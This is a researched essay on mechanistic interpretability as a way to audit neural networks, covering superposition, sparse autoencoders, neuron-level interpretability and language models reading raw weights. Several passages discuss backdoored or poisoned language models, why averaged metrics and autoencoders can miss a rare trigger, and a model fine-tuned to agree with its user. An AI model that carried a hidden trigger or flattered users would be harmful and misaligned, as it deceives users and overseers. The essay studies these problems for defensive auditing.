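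A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that some networks learn a different algorithm for the same task. The original "clock" method adds the two angles, while the "pizza" method uses the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can change which method it learns, and many networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza method side by side. An explanation of one trained network therefore may not apply to another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Even if that is right, an auditor who needs an error rate still has to work out the details of the particular network.

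Modular multiplication seemed much messier than addition, because the networks appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysts' choice of coordinates. If each number is written as a power of a fixed base, multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. In coordinates based on these exponents, the same weights show only a few frequencies. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret networks, but it also means that an auditor who finds no structure may have analyzed the weights in the wrong coordinates.

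### Removing parts to test an explanation

Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation partly by ablation, removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. If the network relies on certain frequencies, as they proposed, removing those should ruin its answers, and removing the rest should do little harm.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They proposed that the network attends far more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one) and copies the number it attends to. If so, the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. When they set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

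An ablation, like any other test, can miss mechanisms that its inputs don't activate. Removing the temperature alarm's second neuron doesn't affect the output when the first sensor reads higher, and removing a backdoor wouldn't affect the output on ordinary inputs. If a network runs several copies of a method, removing any one of them may also make little difference, even though the method is essential. The result can also depend on what value replaces the missing part's output, since the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero there.

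Ablation sometimes gives a clear but unhelpful result. Keane found that removing almost any neuron from the 432-weight network badly hurt its accuracy. This shows that the network uses nearly all its neurons, so an account of only five can't be complete.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues then used their explanation in mathematical proofs about the network's accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is an argument that a certain calculation never overestimates accuracy, whatever weights a network with this architecture has. The second is the result of running that calculation on the actual weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The table shows three of their 102 proof strategies, with accuracies averaged over all 151 networks.

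| Proof | Use of the explanation | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None; run every possible input | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | Splits the network into its main paths | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Uses the whole explanation | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The cubic proof avoids checking most of them by showing that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. This lets it treat many small numbers as a group, using a worst-case assumption about them.

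A proof has to make such assumptions about anything the explanation leaves out. It replaces each unexplained part with whatever values would hurt performance most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Better explanations leave less to replace. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. One refinement separates the average of a nearly constant quantity from its small variations, so the proof assumes the worst only about the variations. Without it, the sub-cubic guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

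Small unexplained errors compound quickly. If ten successive steps can each inflate a number by up to 10%, a worst-case argument must allow for a total error of 159%, even if the real errors mostly cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately before multiplying them, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors cancel. If so, the problem would get worse in deeper networks, where errors can compound over more steps.

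For this network, an auditor would do better to run all 16.8 million inputs, which gives an exact answer. The shorter proofs are interesting because they scale better. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the computation for brute force by at least 64, while the computation for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the sequence's length. However, even the cubic proof's 95.31% guarantee allows errors on nearly 790,000 inputs without identifying them, so it does not help an auditor who is worried about a single trigger.

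### Thousands of explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every such explanation in a network small enough to search. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. For example, a network might compute "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A".

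Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that respond to interventions just as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which steps the network carries out, or where.

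As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues could not exhaustively search a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Looking for the simplest explanation did not single one out.

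Méloux and colleagues leave open whether having many explanations for the same network is a real problem. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough, and physicists have long used different formulations of mechanics that make the same predictions. Whether it matters to an auditor depends on the question the audit must answer. If the specification concerns only outputs, any explanation that supports a valid proof is enough, and the proof remains valid even if other explanations exist. All 45,543 circuit interpretations give the same answers on the four possible combinations of 0 and 1.

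An auditor can go wrong by using one of these explanations to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. Each circuit leaves out part of the network, and a part that makes no difference on the four tested inputs may affect others. ARC's analysis of the ten-weight network avoids this problem because it uses every weight and covers every input. Someone else might describe the six wedges differently, but any correct description would show the network failing on the same inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving in this direction by adopting stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of a network's internal states and justify every omission.

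The fact that several explanations can pass the same tests also matters if the specification covers how the network computes its output. Suppose a bank's rules forbid its credit model from inferring an applicant's ethnicity as an intermediate step. Two explanations of the model might pass the tests equally well, though only one includes that step. An auditor who stopped at the first passing explanation could clear or fault the bank depending only on which one they happened to find.

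## How trained networks spread concepts across neurons

ARC could describe five neurons in its 432-weight network because each holds roughly one quantity, such as the largest number so far. In networks that handle images or text, researchers have often been unable to say what even one neuron stands for. For example, a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. When it is active, an auditor can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and so can't say what the outgoing weights do with the information.

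The standard explanation has been superposition. In this account, the network represents each feature, or property of the input such as "this text is French", as a direction, which is a pattern of activation across the neurons. With more features than neurons, the directions have to overlap. If networks work like this, an auditor has to find the directions before reading anything else. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had argued for superposition announced that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

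### Five features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct it. With five features and two neurons, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

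The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Number the features 0 to 4, and let vᵢ be the direction of length 1 at an angle of 72° × i. If xᵢ is the strength of feature i, the two neurons hold

h = x₀v₀ + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + x₄v₄

To read feature i back, the network measures how far h extends along vᵢ, adds a bias of −0.309 and applies a ReLU:

yᵢ = relu(vᵢ · h − 0.309)

Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The bias is just large enough to cancel the false signal that an active feature produces in its neighbours.

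| Active features (strength 1) | y₀ | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network correctly recovers a single active feature, though slightly weakened, and also recovers two active neighbours. But when features 0 and 2 are both active, each reduces the other's value to 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is negative, so neither appears in the output. Feature 1 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so it appears in the output although it is absent from the input.

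The sum v₀ + v₂ equals 0.618 × v₁, so when features 0 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the two neurons have exactly the same values as when feature 1 alone is present at strength 0.618. No reading rule, whether applied by an auditor or by the next layer of the network, can distinguish the two cases from those activations alone.

The pentagon still works well on average if features are rare. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about one input in 2,000 has exactly two active features whose directions are 144° apart. If each feature is active on 20% of inputs, about one in ten does. Training reduces average error, so it favours the pentagon in the first case. These inputs matter more to an auditor than their frequency suggests, because an attacker who knows the directions can choose an input that contains features 0 and 2.

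The example also produces polysemantic neurons. The first neuron's activation is 1 for feature 0, 0.309 for features 1 and 4, and −0.809 for features 2 and 3. Someone who collected the inputs that activate it most would find three features and might conclude that the neuron has no clear function.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways they can arise. The simplest example is a network with two features and two neurons, whose feature directions are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and a 45° rotation separates them completely.

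### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, an auditor needs a method for finding their directions in a network whose features nobody knows in advance. From 2023 the main method was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one place in the network.
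2. An encoder computes f = relu(E·x + b). The list f has many more entries than x, and training pushes most of them to zero.
3. A decoder computes x̂ = D·f + c, an attempt to rebuild x. Each column of D is a direction of length 1 and serves as one dictionary entry.
4. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the loss |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries, with λ setting the balance.
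5. Researchers, or a language model working for them, look at the text on which each entry is active and give it a label.

Two groups showed in 2024 that this works on commercial models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet and found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they artificially increased its activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A July 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported "very significant progress" on superposition, which the note's author had ranked a year earlier as the field's most important problem.

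An autoencoder never reconstructs a network's activations exactly, and part of the error comes from the loss used to train it. Suppose an activation has strength a along one dictionary direction, and the autoencoder outputs f for that strength. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, where λf is the sparsity penalty, and it is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder outputs 0.9 for a feature of strength 1. Gao and colleagues avoided this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest entries, but their reconstructions still had errors.

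The loss can also be lower for a false explanation than for the true one. In the pentagon, when features 0 and 2 are active, the true explanation uses two entries at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The false explanation uses only feature 1 at strength 0.618, for a penalty of 0.618λ, and reconstructs the activations just as well. Even an autoencoder that had learned all five directions perfectly would therefore minimize its loss by using the wrong feature.

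The method also does not settle how many features there are. Suppose a network represents two breeds of dog by directions 20° apart. A small dictionary does best with one "dog" entry halfway between them, which leaves about 3% of each squared activation unexplained. A larger dictionary has room for both breeds, so the entry splits. Entries can also merge. If "red" and "triangle" are at right angles and both have strength 1, describing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single "red triangle" entry incurs only 1.41λ. The dictionary may then list red triangles as a separate feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The "red" entry may then be inactive on red triangles, in which case a monitor that watched it would miss them.

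### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers can measure how much the reconstruction errors harm the model's performance by replacing x with the reconstruction x̂ and checking how well the model still predicts text. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, when run with their autoencoder's reconstructions, performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting a typical autoencoder degrades a network as much or more, to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the original compute. That estimate covers one autoencoder at one layer, and following a computation through the network requires several. Bushnaq thought people outside the field hadn't noticed the problem because papers usually reported the rise in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from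 4.5 to 5.0, since each further reduction takes much more training. Leo Gao, lead author on the GPT-4 work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind basically agreed. Nanda added that the conversion to compute is hard to do well and guessed that the autoencoders could be useful anyway.

This loss of performance may not matter when looking for an interesting feature, but it is very serious for a complete audit, because the auditor would be reading a noticeably weaker model than the one the developer deploys. The dictionary leaves out whatever makes the original better, and it could leave out a harmful behaviour as well. An autoencoder also learns from recorded activations, so if a backdoor's trigger never occurs in the recorded text, adding an entry for the backdoor does not reduce the training loss.

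Later results with sparse autoencoders were discouraging even for less ambitious uses. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts in 2025, a simple linear classifier trained on the raw activations did better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, particularly on prompts unlike the training examples. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that by December 2025 the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure progress directly. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the blog of the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, cites a similar result from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

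### Taking the weights apart instead

Some researchers concluded that they should decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes to one direction. The pieces add up to the original matrix, and the researchers look for a split in which any given input needs as few pieces as possible.

For example, the first layer of the temperature alarm has weights (1, −1; −1, 1), which are the sum of (1, −1; 0, 0) and (0, 0; −1, 1). Removing the second piece changes nothing when the first sensor reads higher, because the neuron it feeds outputs zero anyway. The same is true of the first piece when the second sensor reads higher. We can therefore describe what each piece does, and because the pieces add up exactly to the original weights, we are not studying a weaker substitute model.

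In a larger network one mechanism may need many pieces, so the method also groups them. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner changed only the measure of similarity used for grouping. He had predicted that a measure based on gradients of the output would best recover the known mechanisms of a small test network, but grouping the pieces that matter on the same inputs worked better. The list of mechanisms depends on this choice, which is a little worrying for an auditor because an unfamiliar network has no known mechanisms to check the choice against.

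The largest network in Mayner's experiment is a language model with 67 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the open models discussed below. The method also has to decide which pieces an input needs by trying sample inputs, so if the first sensor always reads higher in the sample, the piece for the opposite case looks unnecessary. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI describes how it has tried to avoid the problem by training networks with few connections from the start.

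### The case that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed his mind about superposition. In 2020 he and Chris Olah published the canonical example of it, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this circuit and the cat-and-car neuron were both misunderstood, and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

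雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, explains both cases. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It responds to pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels reduce its activation. Researchers had misread it because of their tool, which generated artificial images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training data was full of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the images. The "dog" neurons in the circuit detect symmetrical things facing the camera head-on, which can be cars as well as dogs, and later layers separate the two.

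People can easily find something in common between any two pictures after the fact, so the V shape would be weak evidence if it explained only cats and cars. It is much more convincing because it also explains the flames and water jets. Cammarata adds that he knows of no other published circuit like the one with the car and the dogs.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but 99–100% of those in the retrained version were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features into the same ones. To test this, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to 雷峰网, the ten neurons stayed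 interpretable but covered broader categories, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

These experiments are good evidence against superposition in that network, but they are less useful to an auditor who must examine a model as it is. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were messy again.

### Neuron poles and recursive generalisation

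For language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Since u can be negative, so can the activation. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running total, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. Different inputs may activate each pole. A single neuron that computed x1 − x2 for the temperature alarm would have one pole for "first sensor higher" and another for "second sensor higher".

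In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its loosest measure.

He attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those, as training continues. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find the letters and the phrase unrelated, but each step was a reasonable extension of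 the last.

Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, which an auditor could call one job or three. Cammarata describes the score as a rough guide, which seems right. Recursive generalisation also makes it harder to prove a neuron incoherent, since a patient researcher can connect almost any two things through enough intermediate steps. This explanation is most believable when someone has watched the neuron develop, as Cammarata did with the messiest neurons in InceptionV1.

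### Tests on language models

Other researchers had already begun to return to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation with neurons is as sparse as describing it with autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace which parts of a model matter for a particular prompt.

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested and checked the descriptions in three ways:

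- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage that removing the neuron caused.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

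The third test is the most impressive because it goes beyond the examples the agents worked from. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have more than one meaning.

A neuron can look incoherent because researchers study what activates it and ignore what it then does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread across neurons but still readable. To corrupt a fact, they usually had to alter many neurons, most of which stood for related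 concepts.

A larger model can need a smaller share of its neurons on each token but a greater number of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Qwen3 family, the number rises about sixfold, from 31,000 to 187,000.

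inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's test left alone a "shared expert" that processes every token. With that included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job, which the group plans to test separately. It does mean that "sparse" can still leave an auditor with hundreds of thousands of neurons behind a single word.

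### The replies

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three sceptical responses to the post. Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

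Potts's objection is somewhat weaker since Goodfire published its tests in November. Hilton's is more important for an audit. His 0.01% doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts poles whose main function someone can name. ARC wants to use a network's weights to deduce how well it performs, and names alone help only a little with that. For example, describing nearly a third of the neurons in the 432-weight network did not give ARC an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. There is no agreed unit for understanding, so the exact value of 0.01% isn't very meaningful, but a very low number is reasonable by ARC's standard.

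Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay has not led the large laboratories to resume complete reverse engineering. Seven weeks later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved over the past year from trying to fully understand networks' mechanisms to work that could help safety within about 18 months. The team moved partly out of urgency, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

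### Why readable neurons would not complete an audit

Correct one-line descriptions of every neuron in a model would still leave out how the neurons combine. The two temperature alarms have identical hidden neurons and differ only in the sign of one outgoing weight, so an auditor who had just the descriptions would pass the faulty device too. An auditor therefore has to work out how the neurons combine. In a language model, that includes the attention layers, which move information between tokens and aren't made of the neurons in these studies.

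Researchers write a neuron's description after looking at text that activates it, but an audit also has to cover text that nobody has looked at. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point in response to Goodfire, noting that the field's original aim included anticipating behaviour that nobody expected. A neuron labelled "the Titanic" may do something else entirely when the network processes a string of characters that no corpus contains.

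Readable neurons can help to find problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had planted. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it. A search that finds no problems is harder to interpret. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes an earlier post in which Nanda was optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but wrote that "failure to do so tells us little."

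The unexplained remainder is also larger than the percentages suggest. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, with two poles per neuron, or about 3.3 million poles in total. If 2–4% of them are not understood, that leaves between 65,000 and 130,000, and a backdoor might need only a few. Measures such as a 2.9% rise in loss can't show whether researchers have explained those few, because they are averages over ordinary text. A backdoor that acts on one passage in a billion has practically no effect on the average.

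## The size of large models and the use of language models to read weights

A person reading one weight per second could read all 432 weights of the network that ARC could not fully explain in about seven minutes. Reading a trillion weights would take about 31,700 years without breaks. A thousand people sharing the work, each reading eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need about 139 years.

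A computer can read the file much faster, getting through all two terabytes in under seven minutes if the drive delivers five gigabytes a second. But ARC had read all 432 weights in its network and still couldn't explain the network's accuracy. Relating so many things to one another is harder than reading them.

Qwen3-32B, the open model in Cammarata's preliminary audits, has about 1.6 million neurons. Because the neurons all read from and add to the same running total, any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer. There are about 1.3 trillion such pairs, or about 40 for every weight in the model, and about 7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three. Nearly all of these interactions are probably negligible, but an auditor needs a way to tell which ones are, because a backdoor could depend on one unusual combination.

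### Tracing one prompt at a time

Researchers can make the task much smaller by asking only how a model handled a single prompt. Anthropic published the best-known method for this, circuit tracing, in March 2025. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the neurons' outputs.
2. They run the substitute on one prompt and add a correction wherever its output differs from the real model's.
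3. They hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The result is a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.
4. They remove weak connections, group related features, and test the remaining story by changing those features in the real model.

For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

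Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic added that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work and yield around 250 satisfying accounts.

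Those accounts are also incomplete. The corrections in the second step represent computation that nobody has interpreted. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. The choice of prompts matters even more for a complete audit, since each graph explains the model's computation only on a prompt that somebody tried.

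### Handing the work to language models

People spend much of that time looking at features and deciding what their examples have in common, which a language model can also do. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the researchers scored how well the predictions matched the real activations. Only about 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more out of 1. Goodfire's AI agents now do far better on tests of the same general kind.

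A description of this sort still depends on the text that somebody ran through the model. Feeding the weights to another network would avoid that, and Atkinson (2024) tried this on image classifiers in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. One difficulty is that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes the list of numbers but not what the network computes. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

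Atkinson took a classifier with 1.2 million weights, reset 400,000 of them, and retrained it to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. Atkinson repeated this 60,000 times, then trained a second network, with 400 million parameters, to name the object from the retrained weights. It was right 71.3% of the time when its training data included hundreds of reordered copies of each classifier. It generalised poorly to classifiers that recognised two kinds of object, for which its top two guesses were both right only 1.4% of the time.

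### A general-purpose model reads raw weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose model could do this without special training. They gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that played a simple video game. Astra had no tools and could not run the network. It correctly answered, with 99% confidence, that the game was Breakout. It also named the games that three other networks played and the shapes that three small image generators drew.

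The same post reports that Astra wrote working game-playing networks from scratch and repaired a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Changing 0.016% of that model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues call all of this weight-space programming.

Astra found the fault in Qwen by writing Python programs and running the model, so the repair matters less to an auditor who only inspects weights than it first seems. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the announcement conflates this technique with reading raw weights, which Astra did only for small networks. The fault was a tendency to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33% after the edit, so Astra had helped the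 model finish its answers and had not taught it any mathematics.

Maier also points to a failure more directly relevant to auditing. Astra had to identify which of two copies of a language model had learned to agree with its user. From the weights alone, it was wrong in all four attempts. When the researchers gave it the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked the right copy in all three pairs, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

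### What the games gave away

The day after the post appeared, a team at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day attempt to reproduce its results. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave the four game networks to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, three times each. Each model named the game correctly all 12 times. When the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance. Shuffling keeps every number and destroys only the arrangement, so the models must have been using the arrangement.

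Each network's input is a 10 × 10 board, divided into channels with labels such as "agent" and "obstacles", and each first-layer weight belongs to one cell of one channel. During training, the gradient for such a weight is proportional to its input. If the paddle never enters a cell, the input there is always zero and the weight hardly moves from its small starting value. The first layer therefore becomes a rough map of where things appeared. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) drew these maps with three lines of Python. The map for Breakout clearly shows the paddle's row along the bottom.

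Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games they had designed, to test whether Astra could recover more than the map. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. In all three runs, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly reported that the player collected a mole by stepping on it. An earlier network with less training had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

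In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra described the movement almost perfectly, but it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger every time. The third was a shooting game in which "up" and "down" fire shots. In one of three runs, Astra reasoned that a player who never leaves the middle row must be using those actions for something else, and it correctly inferred that they fire shots, though with only 64% confidence.

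The misses matter more than the successes for an audit, because an auditor usually wants to know what a network does when it finds a mole, rather than where it predicts moles will be.

### Networks that began as programs

Language models did much better on one kind of network. Goworek and colleagues separately asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate a network that plays Breakout into ordinary Python code. The models could analyse the weights with software but were told not to run any part of the network. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both showed that the bricks do not affect the network's moves.

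This is close to a complete audit of a network with 20,486 weights, about 47 times as many as the one ARC failed on. But Astra had written this network rather than training it, first working out a strategy (predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then choosing weights to carry it out. Only 815 of the weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 first-layer neurons do anything. The neurons that choose the move have weights in the hundreds, so they act as on-off switches. In a network trained on the same game, nearly every weight is in use and a typical one is about 0.08.

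Olah's complaint about reverse engineering was that a trained network never had any source code. This network did have source code, and the two models recovered it, so the result is weak evidence about networks that never had any.

A test with handwritten digits suggests how large that difference may be. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write, without seeing any images, a network that recognises the digits 0 to 9. They compared this network with two alternatives on 10,000 test images.

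| Method | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three attempts | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network of the same shape on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and regions of ink, based on what digits look like. Its networks recognised most 0s and 1s but at most 23% of the 9s. Training the same few neurons produced weights that do nearly twice as well, using a method that Astra could not put into rules. The test measures how well Astra writes weights, so it is only indirect evidence about how well it could audit them. Still, a reader who looks for a tidy program in the trained digit network is likely to miss much of what makes it work. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tests also suggest this, since nearly all of Astra's failures there involved weights learned from data.

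### Picking out the poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might audit other models without running them, and Goworek and colleagues tested this. They trained small language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them so that a keyword in the input made them produce gibberish. Astra, which could not run code, received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and had to say which was which.

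The team also tested adapters, small sets of corrections that change how an existing model behaves. The table gives Astra's results. Each choice was between two options, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
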